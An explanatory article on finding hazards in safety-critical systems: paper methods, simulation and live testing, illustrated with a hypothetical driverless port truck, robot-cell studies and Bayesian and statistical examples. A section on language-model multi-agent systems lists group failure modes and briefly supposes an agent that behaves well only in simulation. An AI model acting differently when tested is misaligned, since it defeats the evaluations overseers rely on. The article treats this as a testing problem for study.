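# Finding hazards by testing the live system, and the cost of fixing them late

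## What a hazard is, and the ways to look for one

Safety engineering deals with systems that can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and, more recently, vehicles and robots that use machine learning to navigate. Much of the work is searching for hazards, the dangerous states that such a system can get into. Engineers search with documents and diagrams, with computer simulations, and with live testing, which means running the real machine in real surroundings. Live testing can reveal dangers that nobody predicted, but it can also hurt someone, and it tends to come late in a project, when changes are expensive.

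### Hazards, accidents and risk

Robert Alexander, Ruth Alexander-Bown and Tim Kelly, two University of York computer scientists and a hospital doctor, published a primer on safety engineering in *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008). They take their definition of a hazard from Defence Standard 00-56, the safety standard for UK military equipment. A hazard is "a physical situation or state of a system" that "may lead to an accident", often after some initiating event. Their examples are a car that has lost steering control and a chemical tank hotter than the flash point of its contents.

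Neither example is an accident yet. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the issue of the standard that the York authors quote, defines an accident as an unintended event or sequence of events that causes harm. Harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as death and injury. If a hazard occurs and could have led to an accident but did not, the standard calls that an incident.

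Suppose a company builds a driverless truck to move trailers around a port. An AI model on the truck detects people in the camera images, and the truck stops if someone is in its path. The designers were thinking of people walking across the yard and did not foresee that workers crouch between trailers to connect the brake hoses. The hazard is the state in which the truck is moving a trailer, a worker is crouching between that trailer and the next one, and the truck has not detected the worker. The result is an accident if the trailer hits the worker, or an incident if the worker hears it coming and jumps clear. Someone searching for hazards can learn nearly as much from the incident as from the accident.

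Engineers choose how broadly to define a hazard. The port company could write its hazard more broadly, as "truck moves with an undetected person nearby", which would also cover a worker lying behind a wheel. The York authors say there is no hard rule for this, because hazards are categories that engineers impose on a system to group a huge number of possible accidents and causes.

Hazard has no universally agreed definition, as Rae and Alexander (2011) noted in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*. In the newer issue of the standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a hazard is any item, event, activity or situation with the potential to harm people, property or the environment, but only an event that kills or injures a person counts as an accident. Read literally, this means a truck that can crush only empty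 trailers presents a hazard but can never have an accident. The 2007 wording is more useful for planning a live test because it defines a hazard as a state of the system, which a test team can look for in a recording, and counts a wrecked crane as harm.

Risk has the same meaning in both issues: the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The risk of the whole system is the sum of the risks from every hazard. The York paper describes a common baseline in aviation and process plants, under which all hazards together should cause a fatality no more than once in a million years, though it notes that this varies widely. With targets like that, engineers worry most about hazards that show up rarely, or that show up often but only in certain circumstances, because someone will soon notice a hazard that shows up every day. The port truck has a hazard that depends on circumstances, so a month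 of clean running in an empty yard would be little evidence that the truck is safe on a shift when workers couple trailers by hand.

### Finding hazards, and arguing that the system is safe

Hazard identification means finding and listing the hazards and accidents associated with a system. Engineers then use this list in hazard analysis, where they work out what could cause each hazard and how it could lead to an accident.

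A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Ministry's guidance for its acquisition projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still uses this definition almost word for word. In the simplest layout the York authors describe, the developer argues that the search has found all the hazards, that the design deals adequately with each one, and that the combined risk is acceptable. The argument is informal, closer to a legal case than to a mathematical proof, and it has to convince an independent assessor.

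A claim to have found all the hazards is hard to justify because it means that none remain that nobody has thought of. Rae and Alexander state that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's full set of hazards. The York authors conclude that confidence in completeness can't come from observation alone and must rest on a theory of when it is reasonable to believe that a search has gone far enough.

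Searching for hazards and making a safety case have different standards of success. Reviewing their own work on simulation, the York researchers argue that a search method is worthwhile if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also reports several unrealistic ones, provided that investigating those doesn't cost too much. A safety case can't be judged this way, because one missing hazard can make the estimate of total risk badly wrong. The researchers also worry that a detailed simulation with an attractive animation may lead engineers to treat a lack of findings as proof that no hazards exist. That worry seems to apply at least as much to an impressive live demonstration.

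### Seven ways to look

It helps to order the ways of looking for hazards by how realistic they are, and to ask what is real in each and what the team is assuming.

| Way of looking | What is real | What the team assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis on paper | The knowledge of the people in the room and the documents in front of them | How the system, and everyone near it, will behave |
| Simulation | At most, the software | The surroundings, the sensor readings and the physics |
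| Real components wired to a simulator | The computer, and perhaps the sensors, that the finished system will carry | The scene around the components and the effects of movement |
| Closed site, such as a test track | The whole machine, the ground and the weather | That the site contains the people, objects and habits that matter |
| Shadow mode, in which the system runs on live inputs and engineers record its outputs without acting on them | The place, the people and the inputs | What would have happened next if the outputs had taken effect |
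| Supervised operation, with a person ready to intervene | Everything up to the moment the supervisor steps in | That the supervisor will react in time, and what the system would have done otherwise |
| Full operation | Everything | That future conditions will resemble those met so far |

A live test runs the real system, or a working prototype, in real or near-real surroundings where its actions could have real effects. Closed-site testing, supervised operation and full operation are all live tests. Shadow mode is not, because its outputs have no effect, even though its inputs are live.

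Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, compared four of these approaches for systems that include machine learning: pure simulation, real hardware fed by a simulator, the test track and real-world trials. Their comparison rests on engineering judgement, not measurement, but the pattern in it is plausible. In pure simulation, a team can stage accidents without danger, record everything and repeat a run as often as it likes, but the input is computer-generated, with no jolts from a bumpy surface and no wet or overheated equipment. Testing real hardware with a simulator builds trust in the hardware, but the scene may still be a room full of monitors, and any people taking part may not behave as they would outside.

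Tests on the track and in the real world use real inputs, which may include events that nobody anticipated, so they can be very good at revealing faults. But the team loses control of the conditions, struggles to repeat a result, and finds it harder to tell how or where a fault arose.

More realistic methods also tend to check fewer cases. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. A formal model, which describes a system mathematically as a set of states and events, is often simple enough for a computer to check every state, but it achieves this by leaving out detail. In one of the paper's examples, a worker switches on a robot and walks towards it, the robot stops, and the worker enters its workspace. This sequence of events looks safe, but a real robot takes time to stop, so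 the worker may enter while the arm is still moving. A simulation can include the stopping time, but detailed simulations take so much computing that checking every case is rarely feasible. Live tests are more realistic still, and the paper lists the number of cases needed as one reason why real-world testing is often infeasible.

For the port truck, shadow mode is the first approach in the table that puts the machine among port workers doing their actual job. An analysis on paper includes the crouching worker only if somebody in the room knows how port workers couple trailers. A simulated yard includes one only if somebody has put a crouching figure there or set up a search that tries unusual postures. A closed site has the same weakness, since the people on it are usually staff who walk where the test plan sends them. In shadow mode, a human driver waits for the worker to stand up and the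 log shows that the truck's own software would have driven on, but somebody still has to compare the two.

The paper methods are still useful. As a worked example, the York authors brainstormed the dangers of artificial platelets, a proposed treatment that doctors would inject to speed up clotting after an injury. Two safety specialists and a doctor came up with eight accident scenarios and seven hazards, although no device existed. One of the eight accidents, widespread clotting in many vessels at once, is usually fatal, yet none of the seven hazards led to it. They pointed out this gap themselves and called the list a starting point.

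A finished safety case can combine evidence from several of these approaches. The York authors sketch a case that the platelets would not damage the kidneys, using theory, a simulation, animal tests and clinical trials. Intuitively, each additional kind of evidence adds confidence, but they cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that this intuition can be wrong.

### The phases of a project

What a hazard costs to fix depends on when in the project someone finds it. A project passes through five phases:

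- Requirements: the team settles what the system must do, and where.
- Design: the team decides how the system will do it.
- Build: the team makes the hardware and writes the software.
- Integration and test: the team joins the parts and runs the whole.
- Operation: the system does its job for its users.

Organisations divide the life cycle differently. The Ministry of Defence divides its acquisition projects into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. Its in-service phase matches the operation phase, but the boundaries between earlier phases do not line up exactly.

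Paper analysis can begin as soon as the team has a concept. Simulation needs at least an outline design, and connecting real components to a simulator requires some of those components to exist. A closed-site run or a supervised run needs a working machine, so a hazard that first appears in a live test is usually a late hazard, meaning one found after the team has built the design. But the port company could bolt its cameras to an ordinary tractor during the design phase and record the AI model's output in the yard, months before a driverless truck exists. A reviewer may also find a late hazard by going through the paperwork in the second year of operation. The York paper says hazard identification should start early and continue through every phase, including operation, and in 2007 the Ministry of Defence made review throughout the contract a requirement.

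### The dilemma

Live evidence persuades people more than a prediction does. The York authors write that evidence from real operation carries "far higher confidence" than evidence from earlier models or from tests before operation. They offer this as professional judgement, without data, and the passage concerns operators who track accident rates over a system's working life. A single sighting in one test has none of that statistical weight, but it may be enough to show that a hazard exists. If a simulated truck runs over a simulated worker, the design team can reply that nobody crouches there, or that the real cameras would do better. It is much harder to say either after watching a recording from the yard. Live evidence also has some institutional backing, since the 2007 standard requires the contractor to take remedial action if data from the system's use refute its safety case.

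But the persuasive evidence comes when changes cost more. The York example is one of the platelet hazards, contamination with an infectious agent. A team that recognises the danger at the start can choose a product and a storage method that keep bacteria down. A team that recognises it late may already have committed to a platelet that needs storing at body temperature, which is ideal for bacterial growth. The port truck has the same problem. If the designers had known about the crouching workers during the requirements phase, they could have added a low-mounted sensor to the drawings, or asked the port to change how workers couple trailers. After the build, they need new brackets, new wiring and fresh training data for the AI model, and they have to repeat tests the truck has already passed. The figures for how much more a late fix costs are disputed.

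Getting the evidence can also cause harm. Huck and colleagues list danger among the reasons for not testing under real conditions, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that real-world trials are riskier for third parties than a test track, depending on the precautions in place. The Ministry of Defence applies its 2007 standard to trials as well as to operations, so somebody must identify and manage the test's own hazards before it begins. In the port, the most convincing test would put a real worker in the gap while the truck moves a trailer towards them, but no responsible team would run it. Using a dummy removes the danger to the worker, but the team must again assume that the cameras and the AI model respond to a dummy as they would to a person.

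## Searching for hazards with models first

The port company would normally look for hazards on paper first, with people who know the yard and people who know the machine in the same room, and then move on to simulation.

### Two paper methods on the port truck

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes a diagram of the system, goes through it one function at a time, and pairs each function with a fixed set of guide words. For each pairing, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what harm could follow. For the truck's function of detecting people in its path, four common guide words might produce these entries:

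- No: the truck fails to detect a person, because of a dirty lens, a dead camera or an unusual posture.
- More: the truck detects people who aren't there and brakes hard with another truck close behind.
- Late: the truck detects a person when it is already too close to stop.
- Other than: the AI model labels a person as cargo.

The crouching worker belongs under the guide word "no", but the word only prompts the question. A team that doesn't know about the crouching will write "dirty lens" and go on to the next word.

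STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, works through commands instead of functions. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, describe it in four steps. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the constraints that would rule those hazards out. It then draws a diagram of every controller, with the commands each one sends and the feedback each one receives. Next, it takes each command and asks about four ways in which the command could be unsafe. For two of the truck's commands, the answers might look like this:

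| Command | Not given | Given | Given too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | The truck hits a worker in its path | The truck stops in the path of a crane | The truck is still moving when it reaches the worker | The truck rolls on after the brakes release |
| Move off | The truck blocks a fire lane | The trailer moves while a worker is connecting hoses | The truck pulls away before the worker has stepped clear | Does not apply to a one-off command |

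The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. This step is the least mechanical, and Innes and colleagues quote a description of it as "the usual 'magic' one". In their example, a controller locks a car's doors when sensors report that the wheels are turning. They prove in formal logic that the doors of a moving car will always be locked if the sensor signal and the lock signal both work and a car moves only when its wheels turn. This guarantee fails if a sensor dies, but it also fails if the car slides without its wheels turning. The controller then unlocks the doors of a moving car even though every part is working as designed.

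The truck's software similarly assumes that the path is clear whenever the AI model detects nobody in it. STPA helps here because the team has to trace the "move off" command back to the feedback behind it, and someone can then ask when that feedback would be wrong. Innes and colleagues propose searching a driving simulator for conditions that break such assumptions, though they describe their work as a proof of concept. A team planning a live test can also apply STPA to the test itself.

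### Simulating a group of machines

Suppose the port runs a dozen trucks, a dispatch computer that sends them routes by radio, several cranes, and human drivers who share the same lanes. Engineers call a group like this a system of systems. It's hard to work out on paper what happens if one truck loses its radio link, because the answer depends on where everything else is at the time. Two of the York authors, Alexander and Kelly, developed a simulation method for systems of systems. Alexander set it out in his 2007 doctoral thesis, and he and Kelly published a journal paper on it in 2013. The York primer also summarizes it.

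In the primer's example, the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on which other units receive the report, what their procedures are, and even whether their crews are on edge. Alexander and Kelly add that, in some circumstances, a complex group could have an accident even if nothing fails and every member behaves normally. They leave out hazards that involve only one machine, such as an aircraft crashing after its engine fails, because existing methods handle those fairly well.

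A team using the method starts from a description of the system and lists the accidents it is worried about, such as collisions, and the situations the group will have to work in. It then builds a multi-agent simulation, a program in which each vehicle or person follows its own rules and reacts to the others. The team also lists deviations, which are ways a member of the group could depart from its intended behaviour, such as losing its radio link. To find more, the York researchers apply five guide words to a six-part breakdown of a generic agent, much as a HAZOP team would.

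The team can rarely run every combination of deviations. Twenty deviations that are each either present or absent give more than a million combinations. So the team assigns each deviation a probability and runs only the combinations whose joint probability is above a threshold. The York threshold comes from the nuclear industry and is one in ten million per year of operation, or about one in 100 billion per hour. If each of the port's 20 deviations has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given hour, the team simulates any two together, which have a chance of one in 100 million, but skips any three together, which have a chance of one in a trillion, leaving 211 runs.

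This arithmetic treats the deviations as independent, which can make the result badly wrong. If low sun blinds the cameras of three trucks at once, the chance of losing all three is the chance of low sun. A team that multiplied three probabilities would have skipped that case, so teams should add combinations with a shared cause by hand.

Each run produces a huge log. A machine-learning program goes through the results and produces rules that link deviations to accidents, for example that if aircraft 1 loses its radio, it collides with aircraft 2. The York authors chose decision trees because people can read the rules they produce. *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) illustrates this part of the method on a military system.

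A rule of this kind doesn't explain how an accident happens, so the engineers pick an accident and trace its causes. They use a technique by Lam and Barber, in which a program has a list of possible causal links between types of event. The program finds the earlier events that could have caused the accident, then the events that could have caused those, and so on until it reaches the starting conditions or something from outside the simulation. The engineers then judge whether the chain is plausible. If it is, they can change the machines, how the group is set up or the operating rules.

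The York paper applies the method to two case studies, one hypothetical and one supplied by industry. It reports that the method produced some interesting hazards and that this still needs to be repeated in a real development project.

They also acknowledge that the search may miss a hazard that is in the simulation, because the team has run only some of the combinations. More computing can reduce that problem, but it can't help find a real hazard that is absent from the simulation. They worry that a detailed animation can give false reassurance, and that the tracing tool's explanations may be too convincing. An engineer who has seen one neat account of how two trucks collided may stop looking for other ways they could collide. One remedy would be to have a second engineer explain the same accident from the log before seeing the tool's version.

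### Searching for dangerous worker behaviour

Factory robots that share a space with people pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Safety standards require the robot's owner to consider workers' mistakes as well as the intended procedure, and there are far too many possible mistakes to simulate them all.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, put a virtual worker into a simulated robot cell protected by fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. The worker could combine five walking movements with six upper-body movements, which gives 30 actions at each step and about 656 billion sequences of eight steps. The researchers planted one safety flaw at a time and used a search algorithm that favoured actions bringing the worker close to a fast-moving robot. They ran two versions of this guided search and a random one,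 with ten attempts per flaw and up to 200 sequences per attempt.

| Planted flaw | Random search | Guided search, version 1 | Guided search, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser scanner covers too narrow a zone | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot's elbow sticks out into the maintenance bay | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Part of the safety fence is missing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

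The guided searches were clearly better, but in three of their 60 attempts they still missed a flaw the researchers knew was there. The researchers also chose the worker's starting point for each flaw. They argue that a real user would pick sensible starting points too, which is fair, but a user who doesn't know where the flaw is may pick a less helpful one.

A year later, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) looked at mistakes in the order of work. A simulated worker fetches a part, waits for a robot vehicle to pass, and puts the part down in front of a robot arm. Four possible actions over six steps give 4,096 sequences. The worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the part is put down also matter, and allowing five values for each of these three quantities raises the total to 512,000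 behaviours.

The researchers narrowed this down in three ways:

- They removed impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. That left 266.
- They ranked the remaining sequences by how many basic errors (an added, missing, replaced or swapped action) separate them from the correct procedure, and ran the closest ones first.
- They scored each run for risk and spent the rest of their computing budget on the riskiest sequences, adjusting the speed and position to make them worse.

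The risk score is zero while the robot moves slower than a set speed, typically 250 millimetres per second. Above that speed it is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between worker and robot, so it rises towards 1 as they get closer. If they touch, it becomes 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to the permitted force. The researchers counted any behaviour that scored above 1.7 as hazardous, which means a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force.

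They had again planted flaws in the design. With a budget of 500 simulation runs, the guided search found 34 hazardous behaviours on average and a random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, the guided search found no more than the random search (16.9 against 17.2). However, the behaviours it found were on average 2.6 errors away from the correct procedure, compared with 3.0 for the random search, so a worker is presumably more likely to produce them. A variant that picked sequences at random but favoured high-risk ones did worse than the random search at both budgets.

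The budget probably explains much of this. With 500 runs, the guided search could try all 266 sequences once and still had 234 runs left to make the risky ones worse. With 300, it tried only 180 sequences. Both searches drew from the same 266 sequences, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing impossible sequences helped, and that may have been the most valuable step. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual worker was simple and could not, for example, stray from the normal walking path.

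Two models of the same workplace can also disagree. In their 2022 study, Huck and colleagues used a formal model to list event sequences that might end in a collision, then ran those sequences in a simulator. Making the list took a second at most, while simulating 500 sequences took about half an hour. The combination found more dangerous sequences than searching in the simulator alone. In the more complex of the two workplaces they studied, the formal model and the simulator agreed on 44 dangerous sequences, but the formal model also raised 39 false alarms and missed 11 sequences that were dangerous in simulation. For example, it was too coarse to include an accident in which a worker bending over the workpiece presses the start button with an elbow and the robot then hits the worker's head.

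All three studies used a simulator to determine what was dangerous. The 2022 paper notes that a simulator can differ from the real workplace in the same way that a formal model differs from a simulator.

### A golf cart in a simulator and on rollers

One project did compare a simulator with a real vehicle. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes the TIGARS project's tests on a golf cart that controlled its own speed. The cart used an AI model to recognise people and vehicles, and measured distances with a stereo camera and a lidar, a sensor that uses laser light. The team tested the software on a virtual road, then put the real cart on rollers in a small room, with printed panels of cars and people in front of it. The cart stayed in place, and the team had to scale down its speeds and distances to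 fit the room.

Even so, three problems showed up with the real cart that had not appeared in the simulator:

- The AI model often failed to recognise the printed car and labelled the panel as a bed.
- After a single brake command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had come to a complete stop. The cart's documentation did not mention this.
- The lidar was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured the distance poorly.

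The panel had a lot of white space around the car, which the team thinks is probably why the AI model took it for a bed. That mistake is weak evidence of how the cart would do on a road. The braking behaviour deserves more weight, because it belongs to the cart and would occur anywhere. It also made another fault worse. The software sometimes treated an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close, and one such error was enough to stop the cart. The team proposed making the cart wait for several brake signals in a row. This would prevent needless stops but also delay necessary ones, so the change would need its own hazard analysis.

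Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the simulator tests had focused on the control algorithm, while the new problems came from wrong assumptions about the surroundings and the bought-in equipment. The simulator also fell further and further behind because it processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and its timing varied from one run to the next. The team therefore couldn't repeat a test exactly, and a result that changed after a software update might have changed only because of the timing. The simulator did reveal one real weakness, which was that distance estimates for nearby objects varied widely both on the virtual road and on the rollers.

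### Groups of language-model agents

Some groups of interacting systems now consist entirely of software. A language-model agent is an AI model that generates text, connected to tools, a memory and a way of exchanging messages, so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at organisations that run several such agents together. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", which is close to the York argument about military units. They describe six ways in which a group can fail:

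- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes a mistake and others build on it.
- Communication failures: agents misread messages, lose information or go round in circles.
- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar AI models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be checking independently.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
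- Mixed motives: each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, and the overall result is poor.

A team could use this list to choose deviations for a York-style search. Suppose the port has one agent that summarises maintenance reports and another that assigns trucks to jobs. One deviation might have the first agent summarise "brake fault not cleared" as "brake fault cleared". The simulation would show whether any other agent, or any person, catches the error before the truck goes out with a load.

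This is easier than simulating trucks in one way, because the team can run the actual agents and has to invent only their surroundings, such as the records, the tools and the people who send requests. It is harder in other ways. Huck and colleagues could assume that a robot always reacts the same way to the same behaviour, but a language model may respond differently each time, so the team would have to run each combination many times and count how often it ends badly. And if all the agents use the same AI model, their failures are not independent, so a probability threshold could remove the combinations that matter most.

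Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. They also recommend combining simulation with observational data, comparisons against baselines and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They stress that there are fundamental limits to what anyone can learn before deployment, and they describe the field as young and without mature standards. They concentrate on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones. An agent that behaved well only in simulation would need different methods.

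### What to look for in models and what to look for in the yard

Models are good at combining things the team already knows about. The York authors describe engineering simulation similarly, as a way to study well-understood parts whose combined behaviour is too complicated to work out. If a part is missing from the model or modelled wrongly, running the model more times won't reveal the error.

| Kind of hazard | Can a model reveal it? | Example |
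| --- | --- | --- |
| Known failures that occur together | Yes, unless the team has wrongly ruled the combination out as too unlikely | Two trucks lose their radio links near the same junction |
| Known actions in the wrong order or at the wrong speed | Yes, this is where guided search helps most | A worker reaches the robot before it has stopped |
| A false assumption in the control logic | Yes, if the team writes the assumption down and questions it | A car slides with its wheels locked |
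| A habit that nobody has told the team about | No | Workers crouch between trailers |
| Undocumented behaviour of bought-in equipment | No | A golf cart has to stop completely after one brake signal |
| The response of sensors and AI models to real scenes | Only roughly | A lidar misses an obstacle in the camera's blind spot |
| The effects of years of wear and repair | Poorly | A truck's brakes take longer to stop it than they did when new |

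Small physical details can matter as much as missing habits. The York authors mention the DC-10 airliner that crashed in 1974 because its cargo door was hard to shut. They expect people to discover many aspects of a system's behaviour only in real operation.

A "no" in the table holds only until somebody observes the missing part. Once the port company knows that its workers crouch, it can put a crouching figure into the simulation and try it with every type of trailer, at every speed and in every light, which it could not do with a person. The list of things to measure in the real yard should also include any assumptions that the team wrote down during STPA or while building the simulation and that nobody has checked there, such as how people stand, how long a loaded truck takes to stop or how often the radio drops out.

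## Weighing a hazard seen in a live test

Suppose the port company puts a prototype truck to work in the real yard, with a supervisor on board who can press an emergency brake. On the third day, the truck starts to pull a trailer forward while a worker crouches behind it to connect a brake hose. The supervisor brakes in time. According to the log, the AI model had not detected anyone. The company's simulations have already predicted a dozen other dangers for this truck, none of which has led to a design change. The company has to decide whether this one event should count for more than those predictions.

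### What one sighting establishes

A safety case depends on the claim that the team has found every hazard. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) writes a safety argument in formal logic so that a computer can check it. In his example, the team states that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards and that the system handles each of them, and concludes that the system is safe. Rushby stresses that the first statement depends on human judgement. The usual evidence for it is a document showing that the team followed an accepted procedure.

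A recording of a fourth hazard shows that the first statement is false, however good the document is. The team may still be right about H1, H2 and H3, but the conclusion no longer follows.

The recording can do this because an engineer who relies on it makes few assumptions. The engineer has to argue only that the recording is accurate, that the team has read it correctly, and that the truck and the yard were close enough to normal that day, without having to defend a simulator. The live test also exposed the truck to conditions that nobody had thought to model or may even have known were important. Perhaps the worker's reflective strip was folded out of sight, or wet ground was throwing glare into the camera.

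The recording is much less informative about how often the hazard occurs. If it came after 100 hours of running, a 90% confidence interval for the rate is about once in 21 hours to about once in 1,950 hours. The company knows that the hazard can occur, but not yet whether a truck would meet it every week or every few months.

### A worked example with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before any testing, the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the crouching hazard is real, meaning it would occur in the port's normal work if nobody changed anything.

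They then run a simulation. If the hazard is real, the simulation predicts it with probability 0.8. If it isn't, the simulation still predicts it with probability 0.3, because simulations raise plenty of false alarms. After a prediction, the probability that the hazard is real is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose they had run a short live test instead. A real hazard appears in it with probability only 0.2, since the truck may not meet a crouching worker at the wrong moment. But if the hazard isn't real, the test appears to show it with probability 0.002, which allows for a misread log or some oddity of the test. After a sighting, the probability is

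$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.002 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

The live test is a quarter as likely as the simulation to reveal a real hazard. A positive result from the live test is still much stronger evidence of a hazard, because the test so rarely shows one that isn't there.

| Result | Probability if the hazard is real | Probability if it is not | Chance that the hazard is real, starting from 5% |
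| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation predicts the hazard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Simulation does not predict it | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5% |
| Live test shows the hazard | 0.2 | 0.002 | 84% |
| Live test does not show it | 0.8 | 0.998 | 4% |

A clean live test lowers the chance that the hazard is real only from 5% to about 4%. On these numbers, a clean simulation lowers it further, but only if the simulation can represent the hazard. If workers in the simulated yard walk but never crouch, the simulation will come out clean whether or not the hazard is real, and the chance stays at 5%. If the engineers think there is a 50% chance that their simulation can represent the hazard, a clean result lowers the chance that the hazard is real to about 3.6%.

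Live tests can have the same defect. If a real hazard had an independent 20% chance of appearing in each test, ten clean tests would lower the probability that it exists from 5% to about 0.6%. But if the team has removed the port workers from the yard and the hazard can't appear without them, the probability stays at 5% however many tests come back clean.

The 0.002 matters most and is probably the hardest number to estimate. If it were 0.02, the sighting would justify a belief of only 34%, and at 0.05 it would justify 17%, not much more than the simulation did. So anyone who doubts a live result should try to show that the test could easily have produced it without a real hazard.

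The 84% also applies only to a single test. If the company ran 500 such tests, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false sighting, while a real hazard of the assumed kind should appear about 100 times. If only one test showed the hazard, that would suggest either a mistake or a much rarer hazard than the engineers had in mind, and they would have to study the recording to find out which.

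### How long a clean record has to be

A clean record can support a claim about frequency, but it has to be a long one. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 hand couplings without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the truck fails in fewer than about one coupling in 100. The same rule applies to hours of running, so a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours needs about three million hours without a failure. A dozen trucks running day and night would take more than 28 years to reach that total, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

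The rule assumes that the probability of failure stays constant and that the trials don't influence each other. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions for self-driving vehicles. If the port company installs a new AI model every month, it can't simply add up the hours from different months. A dozen trucks together run for about 8,800 hours in a month, which supports a bound of one failure per 2,900 hours.

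A team can reach enough confidence with less data by using what it already knows. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, in which the team states only the prior beliefs it can justify, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the most pessimistic result. The reliability of that result depends on how sound the stated beliefs are.

### Waiting for trouble or staging it

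A test team can wait for difficult situations to arise or stage them. In mile-based testing, a vehicle does its ordinary work, so situations arise as often as they do in real life. In scenario-based testing, the team divides that work into types of situation and stages examples of each in a simulator, on a test track or on public roads. According to Zhao and colleagues, the industry prefers scenario-based testing because demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take millions or billions of miles.

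Their comparison uses a simple model. The vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction $q$ of everyday situations. If testing reveals the fault, the team repairs it completely and introduces no new one. After $t$ random situations, the expected probability of failure is $q(1-q)^t$. With scenarios, the team runs $t_i$ tests of type $i$, each with a chance $d_i$ of revealing the fault, and the expected probability is

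$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Suppose the fault affects only one type of situation, and the team divides its tests equally among $n$ types. Scenarios do better than mileage if that type makes up much less than $1/n$ of everyday work, and worse if it makes up much more.

Suppose the company divides the port truck's work into 20 types of situation and has time for 200 tests. It doesn't know that the truck fails to detect the worker in 10% of hand couplings. It could test 200 situations drawn at random from the truck's work, or stage ten of each type. If hand couplings make up 1% of the work, the random tests have an 18% chance of revealing the fault, while the staged tests have a 65% chance. If hand couplings make up 30% of the work, the random tests are almost certain to reveal it, and the staged tests still have a 65% chance.

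But if hand coupling isn't on the list, the team stages no couplings and its tests can't find the fault, whereas ordinary running in the real yard still has an 18% chance of finding it.

Zhao and colleagues also object to counting the faults that a method finds. They cite a study by Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. A team could fix many such faults and hardly improve safety. Mileage tends to reveal the faults that people will actually meet. To work out the remaining risk, a team needs the failure rate for each scenario type and that type's share of everyday work, not just the number of types it has covered. For example, if hand couplings make up 1% of a truck's work and it fails in 10% of them, they cause failures in 0.1% of all situations.

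### Checking a simulator against real runs

A team can also use its live results to judge its simulator. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. The team estimates the failure rate once from real runs and once from simulated ones, and the simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen level of confidence. In formal terms, the simulator passes if

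$$\Pr(|\hat{\theta}^s - \hat{\theta}^r| < \epsilon) > 1-\alpha$$

where $\hat{\theta}^s$ is the simulated estimate, $\hat{\theta}^r$ the real one, $\epsilon$ the tolerance and $1-\alpha$ the confidence. They illustrate it with made-up counts of near misses, a tolerance of two percentage points and a required confidence of 95%.

| Stage | Real near misses | Simulated near misses | Confidence that the estimates are within tolerance |
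| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First comparison | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83%, so the simulator fails |
| More simulated runs | The same 500 runs | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91%, so it fails again |
| An improved simulator | The same 500 runs | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95%, so it passes |

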